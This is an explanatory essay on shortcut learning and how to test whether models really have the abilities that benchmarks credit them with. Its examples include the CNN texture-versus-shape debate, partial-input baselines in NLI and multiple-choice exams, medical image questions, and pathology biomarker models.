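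Comparative psychologists, who study the mental abilities of different species, have a rule from Lloyd Morgan, who advised them in 1903 not to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher psychological process if a lower one could fairly account for it. Geirhos and colleagues propose a version for machine learning: "Never attribute to high-level abilities" what shortcut learning can adequately explain.

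The rule is most persuasive when the only evidence is an i.i.d. test, which a model can pass by using a shortcut. It also puts the burden of proof on the developers who claim an ability, because they can test it under new conditions more easily than a sceptic can search through endless possible cues. In medicine, wrongly crediting a model with an ability can harm patients, while wrongly doubting it may only delay the model's use, although a delay can harm patients too.

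A shortcut "adequately" explains a score only if someone has shown that it could produce that score, not just that it might exist. One way to show this is to give a model only part of the input and see how well it does, which the next section covers. Geirhos and colleagues also state that neural networks can acquire high-level abilities.

One objection to Morgan's Canon is that there is no agreed ranking of processes from low to high. A model that adds two numbers between 0 and 999 could have memorised a table of all one million sums, or it could have learned to add the digits and carry. Recalling a memorised answer seems the lower process in Morgan's sense. But the addition procedure has a much shorter description than the table, and Marty and colleagues use description length to predict which rule a network learns. The Canon could therefore favour either explanation, depending on what "lower"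 means.

A single network can also contain both a general procedure and a shortcut, so asking which one it has can be the wrong question. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses experiments in which small networks learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A network could already have formed a general procedure for new sums while memorised answers still interfered with it. Its score on new sums improved only after further training removed the memorised answers.

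Another objection is that sceptics may be biased against crediting machines with abilities. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics have examined the performance of AI systems sceptically, but have seldom looked as hard at the human performance they compare it with. If people also use context and superficial cues to recognise things, a machine that does so does not necessarily fall short of them.

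Millière and Rathkopf describe a related error, "mechanistic chauvinism", which is treating any substantial difference from the human strategy as proof that a machine's solution lacks generality. They argue that a model that has learned a general way to add is competent at addition, even if people add differently. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes mechanisms that are sufficient for a visual task from those that are necessary. The way humans do a task shows that one mechanism is sufficient, but others might also work.

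Shortcuts still fail when conditions change, however human or inhuman they look, but these objections limit what the Canon can settle. It is a reasonable guide to which explanation to test first, though it cannot replace the test. Millière and Rathkopf quote the philosopher Elliot Sober on the same debate about animals: "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

### A failed test may not show a missing ability

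A model can pass a test without the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from competence, which is its capacity to do the task under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a knowledgeable student who panics performs badly despite having it. Chaz Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) argues that research comparing people with machines has neglected this distinction. It focuses on image classification and argues that a "species-fair" comparison must equalise the superficial constraints that keep people or machines from showing their competence.

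Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary factors" for causes of failure that lie outside the ability under test. One study they discuss used two methods to measure whether language models are sensitive to grammar. Researchers asked the models which of two sentences, such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied", was better, and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed more sensitivity to grammar than the answers did, so a model could apparently track the grammar without being able to answer a question about it.

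Unequal preparation can have a similar effect. In one comparison, people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The amount of computation can also affect the result. An experimental model that could run for a variable number of internal steps chose the wrong word to complete a sentence after a few steps and the right one after more.

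Shortcuts are hardest to diagnose when researchers change a test to remove a suspected cue and the model's score drops. In letter-string analogies, for example, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves two places. Language models matched or surpassed average human performance on problems like this. Other researchers then used an alphabet in an unfamiliar order, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The original team replied that the new version also requires counting positions in the unfamiliar alphabet, which those models did badly without a tool for running code.

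Millière and Rathkopf use this dispute to show that a task demand can be trivial for people but disruptive for a model. The reply is plausible, but the same kind of defence could be used to excuse almost any failure, so it needs a separate test. For example, researchers could ask the models only to find the letter two places further along in the new alphabet. If the models can do that and still fail the analogies, trouble with counting does not explain the failure. Researchers could also disagree about whether finding the next letter in a given order is part of reasoning by analogy or a separate ability. The answer depends on what they mean by reasoning by analogy, so they should define it before they run the test.

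### Do image networks use texture or shape?

A long-running dispute shows how much these distinctions matter. Researchers disagree about whether networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, recognise a cat by its outline or by its fur.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, began with silhouettes and line drawings, which contain shape but little or no texture. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognised far fewer of them than people did. The researchers saw that this might be a performance failure, because networks trained on photographs had never seen such pictures. They therefore made images that looked more natural but contained contradictory cues:

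1. They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.
2. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the visual style of another, to combine the shape from one picture with the texture from another. One result was a cat with elephant skin.
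3. They made 1,280 such images, five for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of them the two categories were the same, which left 1,200 with a real conflict.
4. They showed the images briefly to ten people, who chose one of the 16 categories, and gave the same images to the networks.
5. They discarded answers that matched neither cue, and calculated what share of the rest matched the shape.

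People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers, while the networks mostly chose the texture. AlexNet chose the shape in 42.9%, GoogLeNet in 31.2%, ResNet-50 in 22.1% and VGG-16 in 17.2%. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, its share of shape answers rose to 81%. The preference for texture therefore came from the training data and was not built into that type of network.

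The study also reported reasons for caution. Many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. The networks' preference for texture was also weaker when the researchers instead created the conflict between shape and texture by filling one object's silhouette with another object's texture.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the method. The transferred "texture" also carries colour and pieces of shape. It covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the image than the shape does. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

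They instead weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. They took 800 images from the same 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. They cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a three-by-three grid to disrupt global shape and a six-by-six grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people classified the images by choosing from written category names. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

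| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet (another CNN) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP (trained on images with text) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

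Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. Better training reduces this dependence, as the two versions of ResNet-50 show. Subject matter also affects which features a model depends on. With the same type of network, models for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, and models for medical images more on colour.

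The comparison between columns is less reliable than it looks because the manipulations were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in the images, while the six-by-six shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Some of the difference between 79.5% and 27.6% may therefore reflect how much information each manipulation removed. The researchers acknowledge that their methods reduce cues without eliminating them. They also repeated their tests on several image collections with a blur that removes more texture and found broadly similar results, which partly addresses this concern.

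Shuffling also adds straight edges where the pieces meet. To check whether these edges caused the failures, the researchers drew the edges from an eight-by-eight shuffle onto unshuffled images. The basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the edges alone and 7% with the full shuffle. Losing the shape clearly matters, but the edges alone also lowered accuracy considerably, though they interrupt some of the object's contours too.

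The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A network might classify an object by its texture whenever texture is available, and otherwise by its shape. In the cue-conflict test, it would always follow texture and so appear completely biased towards it. If researchers removed the texture from ordinary photographs, the network would switch to shape, lose no accuracy, and so appear not to depend on texture. The cue-conflict test measures which cue a network follows when two disagree, while suppression measures how well it performs with less of one cue. A small loss of accuracy under suppression may therefore mean that the network can use another cue, even if it normally relies on the suppressed one.

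Part of the disagreement also comes from how the two teams define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues count an image of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues classify the shapes of an object's parts as local shape, which includes some of what Geirhos and colleagues call texture. The results are close on the contrast that the cue-conflict study emphasised, between local detail and an object's overall form. Shuffling nine large pieces of an image hurt the basic ResNet-50's performance much less than shuffling 36 small ones.

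A newer analysis, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), finds problems with both the images and the scoring. It points out that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape score, 80%, as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could choose any label, they named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average. When they could choose only from preselected labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. Shape answers therefore made up 16% of all shape and texture answers under the first rule and 40% under the second.

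Kim and colleagues built a replacement with 6,000 images that present each cue separately. Ten of its categories are ones people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten are ones they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. They score each cue by how high the network ranks the correct label among all labels: first place earns 1, second 1/2 and hundredth 1/100. Texture accounted for 0.49 of a standard ResNet-50's combined score on this test, almost exactly half, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

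This doesn't settle the dispute, because it measures how well a network can use each cue alone, in categories chosen to make that cue informative. Kim and colleagues validate their benchmark partly by showing that it gives the results they expected, such as a stronger preference for shape after training designed to encourage that preference. This is weak support, because the effects of such training are in question.

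### How to word a result

The claims "CNNs are biased towards texture" and "CNNs are not biased towards texture" both leave out the conditions that make the underlying results compatible. Such unqualified claims can be repeated for years. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025), a survey of AI evaluation, still describes models trained on ImageNet as "displaying strong texture bias", without saying which models or which test.

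A careful statement names the model and how its developers trained it, the data, what the researchers changed, and how they scored the answers.

| Claim that goes too far | Claim that matches the test |
|---|---|
| CNNs recognise objects by texture | On style-transfer images from 16 categories, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose the texture in 78% of the answers that matched either cue |
| CNNs do not rely on texture | A ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy after a filter removed roughly half of the texture |
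| The model can reason logically | The model answered a given share of GSM8K's grade-school word problems correctly, some of which may have been in its training data |
| Language models cannot reason by analogy | The tested models solved fewer letter-string analogies with an unfamiliar alphabet and no tool for counting |

People want to know about abilities, and no finite set of tests could prove one beyond doubt, so researchers can use words such as "recognise" and "reason" without such proof. But they should claim an ability only across the kinds of change that the model has handled in tests. If a network still identifies cats when researchers separately change the background, texture and lighting, they can say that it recognises cats across those changes, but they have not yet shown that it would recognise a cat from an unusual angle.

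## Can a model do well without the information the task needs?

Researchers can test whether a shortcut could produce a given score by withholding the information the task should require and measuring how well a model does without it. For example, nobody who reads only the second of two sentences should be able to tell whether it follows from the first. Researchers call a model given only part of the input a partial-input baseline.

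Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the first four steps of the usual procedure, and a comparison completes it:

1. Decide what the task needs, and choose a part of the input that leaves it out.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part, keeping the labels.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.
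5. Compare its score with guessing and with a model that sees everything.

Guessing can mean choosing at random or always giving the most common label. The part of the input that remains can be a single known fact, such as a tumour's grade. The next section describes a comparison between tumour grade and pathology models.

With large language models, researchers often prompt an existing model with the reduced input instead of training a model on it. This tests whether that particular model can already answer without the missing part, whereas training tests whether the data contain a cue that a model could learn. A low score from prompting is weaker evidence that the data contain no cue than a low score after training, because the prompted model has had no chance to learn one.

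### Sentences, arguments and image patches

The method became prominent in natural language inference. To build SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, researchers showed online workers a photo caption, called the premise. The workers wrote three sentences, called hypotheses: one that had to be true given the caption (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that had to be false (contradiction).

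Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only which words and pairs of neighbouring words they contained. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On the two test sets of the more varied MNLI, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

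The workers' habits explain much of this. They often wrote contradictions by adding "nobody" or "no", or by saying that someone was sleeping. They made neutral sentences by adding a purpose or an adjective, and entailed sentences by using general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". The instructions may have encouraged the use of general words, because their example turned two dogs running through a field into "There are animals outdoors". Length was also a cue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral.

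Gururangan and colleagues then tested models that saw both sentences. The best one scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap is some evidence for this, but some examples may be easy for both models because their wording is clear.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural network on ten such datasets. Without the premise, it was more accurate on six of them than always guessing the most common label. On one of those six it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for a model given both sentences (80.6%). On the other four it did no better than that guess. These were the four smallest datasets, with 10,000 examples or fewer, so the network may have had too little data to learn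 any cues they contained.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examines a task in which a model is given a claim and a reason and must choose which of two assumptions connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. The language model BERT reached 77% accuracy in its best run, close to the 80% average of people without training in the task.

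Given only the two assumptions, BERT still scored 71% in its best run. One cue was the word "not", which appeared in only one of the assumptions in 64% of the examples. In those examples, the assumption containing "not" was correct 61% of the time. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao added these gains to the 71% and concluded that cues accounted for the whole 77%. The sum is weak evidence because it uses only the best runs. Adding the reason lowered the median score from 68% to 57%.

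In their next, much more convincing experiment, they added a copy of each example with the claim reversed, so that the other assumption became the right one. For example, the claim that Google *is* a harmful monopoly needs the assumption that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each assumption was now right once and wrong once, so its wording alone no longer helped to identify the right answer. BERT, trained on the original arguments, averaged 50% on this test, and its best run reached 53%.

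In image recognition, researchers can withhold the arrangement of an image's parts. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, altered a ResNet-50 so that it scored each small patch of an image separately for every category, then averaged the scores, ignoring where the patches were. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, from images of 224 by 224, the right category was among the network's top five answers 80.5% of the time, about as often as for AlexNet. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the figure was 87.6%. Random guessing would give 0.5%, since ImageNet has 1,000 categories.

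A model can therefore do well on ImageNet without knowing how the parts of an object fit together. Some patches did not show the object at all. For example, the networks often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold up their catch.

Brendel and Bethge also checked whether ordinary networks behave similarly. They covered several patches one at a time and then all together. If a network treats patches separately, the effect of covering them all should equal the sum of the individual effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but less so for deeper networks. The patch result shows that a model can do well on ImageNet by treating patches separately, and this comparison suggests that some standard networks come close to doing so.

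### Answering from the options alone

In a multiple-choice exam, the equivalent test is to hide the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), language models that saw only the answer options did significantly better than the majority baseline in 11 of 12 comparisons. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without the question.

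| Benchmark | Content | Guessing | Options alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a passage continues | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | Corrected subset of HellaSwag | 25% | 93% |
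| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images, with the image also hidden | 10% | 51% |

Attempts to repair a benchmark can leave cues in place or add new ones. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag chosen to reduce its known problems. Without the question, prompted models did worse on it than on HellaSwag, but the trained model did better. For MMLU-Pro, a language model wrote extra wrong options to make guessing harder, but options from a different writer can be easier to recognise as wrong. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found hypothesis-only cues in inference data written by language models too. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on human ones, which suggests that the models write in similar ways.

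The MMLU-Pro result also depends heavily on whether the model is prompted or trained. Without the question, Qwen3-4B scored 23% when Chandak and colleagues only prompted it and 41% after they trained it. Even 41% is a lower bound on what a model can score without the question, because another model might find more cues.

Sometimes a model that sees no image does better than people who see it. *PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) presents a benchmark of 3,000 pairs of images and captions that tests whether models recognise sarcasm. A classifier that saw only the captions was right 99.6% of the time, while two people who saw both were right 85.8% of the time. The sarcastic captions came from social media and models wrote the others, so the classifier could tell them apart by style. The researchers reported this problem and treated ordinary accuracy on the benchmark as an upper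 bound on how sensitive a model is to the relation between image and caption.

A model can also do well using position alone. Some benchmarks test whether a model can find the step where an AI agent, a system that works through a task in many steps, made its decisive mistake. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that in one set of tasks, τ-bench, replaying the run could confirm such a step for only 11.1% of failures. For the rest, the label followed a convention and usually marked the point where the agent gave up. Where most labels are of this kind, choosing the last step every time is almost always correct.

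### Medical questions without the images

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to six collections totalling 7,706 medical exam questions with images. Their main panel had 13 configurations of models with downloadable weights, from the MedGemma, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-VL families. They gave the models four versions of each question. The table shows the panel's average and the results for four individual models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was not part of the panel.

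| Model sees | Panel average | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-27B | MedGemma-27B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% | 73.3% | 68.0% | 48.0% | 37.5% |
| Question and options | 54.0% | 61.6% | 56.6% | 43.9% | 35.4% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 52.3% | 47.9% | 32.2% | 29.5% |
| Options only | 29.7% | 32.1% | 31.4% | 18.6% | 27.5% |

Random guessing would score about 22%. The panel average may be unreliable, because the 13 results that Wang and colleagues list for individual models average only about 52% with everything visible and 46% without the image. But by either set of figures, the models kept about four fifths of their advantage over guessing without the image.

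Adding the image to the options raised the panel average by 14 points, so these results don't show that the models ignored the images. But the text and the image often point to the same answer, just as a doctor may suspect a disease from the patient's history before looking at the scan. A high score on these questions is therefore poor evidence that a model can read medical images, even when its answers are sensible.

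Wang and colleagues also trained two models to answer without images and tested them on 3,743 held-out questions. The first was given the question and the options, and scored 53.8%. The second was given only the options, measurements such as their length, and the name of the collection the question came from, and scored 38.1%. On one collection, MedThinkVQA, the second model scored 57.8%, compared with 20% for guessing.

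The researchers edited the options to test whether models relied on particular cues. In 306 questions where the right option was the longest, they lengthened one or two wrong options. Average accuracy across 17 model configurations fell by 6.6 percentage points. Models chose the lengthened options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often, so the edit did not simply make the questions harder in general. The new wording may also have made the wrong options more plausible. But in a separate test where models saw only the options, shortening the right option made them choose it 6.8 points less often.

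Two other edits had smaller effects. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points when wording about place or direction no longer made the right option stand out, and by 3.5 points when the wrong options no longer contained giveaway words such as "always" and "only". Each of these tests used 101 questions.

Cues in the images mattered less consistently. Removing arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 images lowered one Qwen model's accuracy by 3.75 points, but GPT-5.4's by only 0.05. Medical devices, like the chest tubes in the pneumothorax example, rarely gave the answer away. Wang and colleagues confirmed only nine cases among 1,347 candidate questions, including those involving other treatment materials.

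Finally, they selected 1,000 questions from three of the collections, filtering out or repairing those with shortcuts, and named this set MedQA-MM. Models averaged 5.2% on it with the question and options, 12.3% with only the options, 28.5% with the image and options, and 26.6% with all three.

The 5.2% is below the roughly 20% that models would score by guessing if the text were uninformative. The likely cause is the selection. Removing questions that models can answer from the text leaves many whose text leads models to a wrong option. Selecting for difficulty may also collect faulty questions. When medical experts examined 70 of the models' errors, they attributed 29 mainly to problems with the question or its data. Wang and colleagues describe the set as "shortcut-mitigated, not shortcut-free".

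### Models may not use a cue that the baseline finds

A partial-input baseline is either a different model from the one being examined or the same model given only part of the input. If the baseline gets 70% of a test right and the full model gets 91%, the full model might use the baseline's cue on every example where that cue works, or on none.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models ignore the premise when they can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. On SNLI, a RoBERTa model given only the hypothesis scored 70%, and one given both sentences scored 91%. They took examples that a simple model could get right and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct, but kept the hypothesis the same. One hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The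 original premise contradicted this because she was walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carried her through the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answer and been wrong.

They made 300 such examples from SNLI, 50 for each change from one label to another. The model with both sentences got about 73% right, so it clearly used the premise. In a related task with another 300 examples, accuracy was about 75%. But in the first task, accuracy was only 42% when the right answer changed from neutral to entailment, compared with 76% to 90% in the other five groups, so the "they don't" in the title is too strong. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets and found that models with the full input may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

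On the argument task, a baseline also did well with only part of the input, but BERT fell to chance when the cue stopped working. The amount of data may explain some of the difference from SNLI. The argument task had 1,210 training examples, while SNLI had hundreds of thousands, and the description-length account by Marty and colleagues predicts that models learn simple shortcuts when data are scarce. But the models and tasks also differed, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause.

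### A weak baseline does not clear the dataset

A cue can also lie in a combination of parts, so a baseline given only one part cannot find it. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The table shows which label each combination stood for.

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
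| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears with all three labels, so one code word alone doesn't help a model predict the label. A model that sees both code words can label every example without understanding either sentence.

Real data contain weaker versions of this. On SNLI, Feng and colleagues' hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples that the first model had failed. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the added word was "camera", and the model correctly switched from entailment to contradiction, probably because people in the training captions smile at cameras. A person could make the same guess, but it would still be a guess made without reading the full premise.

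A baseline can also be too weak to find a cue that is there. SWAG, an earlier benchmark about how a situation continues, used wrong answers chosen to fool a set of partial-input and other simple models. BERT, given the full input, then solved it easily. Feng and colleagues suggest that this kind of filtering may produce datasets just hard enough to defeat the models used as filters. A low baseline score is therefore evidence only about the model tested and the part of the input it was given.

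### A capable model may work out what is missing

Early baselines were mostly simple classifiers, so a high score without the question or premise suggested that they relied on a superficial cue. But current language models may be able to reconstruct the missing part. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks. All beat guessing, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions.

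The researchers then read 180 of the explanations that three models wrote before answering ARC questions. Some described superficial tricks, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed what the question was. The guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model chose the right option, and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one.

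These explanations may not describe how the models reached their answers. The researchers treat them as "soft evidence", after checking, for example, that the explanations mentioned cues they had planted in the options. They also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the questions during training.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned the distinction into a rule. It counts a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer does not match the real one. If the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model that picks the soda can because it is the only drink has used a shortcut, but a model that works out that the question is probably about recycling has not. When GPT-5 judged whether the inferred and real questions matched, it agreed with human judgements in 82%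 of cases, while always answering "no shortcut" would have agreed in 64%.

Whether it is acceptable for a model to infer the missing part depends on the purpose of the test. In a science exam, the model needs some of the knowledge being tested to work out that the options concern recycling. But a hospital may want a model to read scans. A model that instead infers from the patient's history what the scan probably shows may answer most exam questions correctly and still miss the patient whose scan shows something else.

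## What happens when the suspected cue is changed?

A partial-input baseline can show that a cue is enough for a good score, but not that a particular model relies on it. To find out, researchers change the cue and see whether the model's output changes too, as Pfungst did with Hans. They can do this in four ways:

- They can regroup existing test data by whether the cue points to the right label. Lower accuracy where the cue misleads suggests reliance, but the groups may also differ in other ways.
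- They can collect or write new examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label. If the model makes the mistakes that the cue would lead to, the evidence is stronger, though new examples may also be harder or unfamiliar.
- They can edit inputs so that only the cue changes. A change in the output then proves reliance on the cue for those inputs, provided that the edit altered nothing else.
- They can train a range of models that encode the cue more or less strongly. If the models' behaviour changes with the encoding, that way of training produces models that use the cue, though this doesn't show how much any one of them does.

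### Choosing a good o.o.d. test

Many of these tests use out-of-distribution data. Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a good o.o.d. test:

1. The data must differ clearly from the training data, whether or not people can see the difference. Researchers can check this by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart.
2. The test must have a well-defined intended solution. White noise would be new to a network trained on photographs, but it has no right label.
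3. Most current models should struggle with it.

They include the third condition because time is limited and most conceivable tests are uninteresting. They also expect tests to need revision as models improve, and give the example of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of common-sense questions designed to leave little room for shortcuts. When language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers found that it contained more shortcuts than its designers had expected.

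The condition makes sense for a public benchmark, which cannot rank models once nearly all of them pass, but it makes less sense for diagnosis. A hospital that suspects its network of using the left-right marker learns something from a test with swapped markers, even if every other network passes. The condition would also turn a good test into a bad one once developers fixed the problem, although they would still need the test to check that it had not come back.

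Choosing tests by difficulty can also make failures harder to interpret. ImageNet-A, one of the benchmarks that Geirhos and colleagues list as encouraging, contains natural photographs that several leading networks consistently misclassified. A failure on it doesn't show which cue caused the error, and selecting photographs this way may bring in ambiguous or mislabelled ones. For diagnosis, a more useful third condition would be that the test changes the suspected cue but not the intended features. ObjectNet, another benchmark on their list, comes closer because it lets researchers separate the effects of background, rotation and viewpoint.

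### Regrouping existing data

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 photographs of birds. In 950 of them the background is the usual one, such as a duck on a pond, and in 50 it is the reverse, such as a duck in a wood. A model labels 97% of the usual photographs correctly and 40% of the reversed ones. Its average accuracy is

0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 40% = 94.15%.

The model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, called its worst-group accuracy, is only 40%. Yet a second model that got 94% right in both groups would rank 0.15 points behind the first on average accuracy.

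Guessing between two labels would give 50%, so 40% suggests that the background pulls the model towards the wrong answer. But with only 50 photographs, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the model's true accuracy on such photographs could be slightly above 50%. The gap between 40% and 97% is still much too large to be due to chance.

Researchers often use a real dataset of this kind, called Waterbirds. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes its 4,795 images, which combine birds from one photo collection with backgrounds from another. Its four groups pair each label (waterbird or landbird) with each background (water or land). A model with standard training reached only 60% on the minority groups, in which bird and background do not match. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) provides the data and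 scripts for choosing other backgrounds and group sizes, so researchers can vary how well the background predicts the label.

Low worst-group accuracy is harder to interpret on ordinary photographs. Waterbirds on land may be sitting on nests, half hidden by grass, or may belong to species the model has rarely seen. The model could then fail because of the bird rather than the background.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on which examples are in the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species appeared in the minority group of Waterbirds. On the original data, a training method called PDE had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method, but its performance fell by about 34.7% after the change. A good worst-group score may therefore not hold for other birds on the same backgrounds.

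Developers can calculate worst-group accuracy only for groups they have thought of and labelled, whereas OODSelect can find failing subsets without such labels.

### Tumour grade and gene mutations

Regrouping has recently cast doubt on a type of medical model. Pathologists examine thin, stained slices of a tumour under a microscope and grade the tumour by how abnormal the tissue looks. Finding which genes have mutated usually takes a separate laboratory test. Researchers have therefore trained networks to use images of these slices to predict mutations and other biomarkers, which are measurable signs that help doctors choose a treatment.

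Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues examined such networks in a 2026 *Nature Biomedical Engineering* study. They used data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). They measured which biomarkers tend to occur together or exclude each other, and trained models to predict individual biomarkers. They then divided the patients by another biomarker, tumour grade or total number of mutations, and measured the models' performance within each group. To help judge the results, they used permutation tests, which shuffle data many times to see what differences chance alone produces.

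This works like the two-hospital example, with the tumour's grade in place of the hospital. If high-grade tumours have the mutation more often, a model that recognises only the grade can do well across all patients, but it will do no better than guessing among patients whose tumours have the same grade.

One of their examples is colorectal cancer, in which mutations in the gene BRAF often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* reports that the models used signs of MSI to predict BRAF mutations. Patients with high MSI often respond to immunotherapy, while doctors treat a common BRAF mutation with drugs that block the mutated protein and related signals. A model that confuses the two could therefore point a doctor to the wrong treatment.

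The replies to reviewers in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* include detailed results from two models for the gene TP53 in endometrial cancer. One model predicted only TP53 mutations, and the other predicted several biomarkers at once.

| Patients | Model | AUC, all grades | AUC, high grade only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training data | TP53 only | 0.83 | 0.77 |
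| Same collection as the training data | Several biomarkers | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Outside collection | TP53 only | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Outside collection | Several biomarkers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

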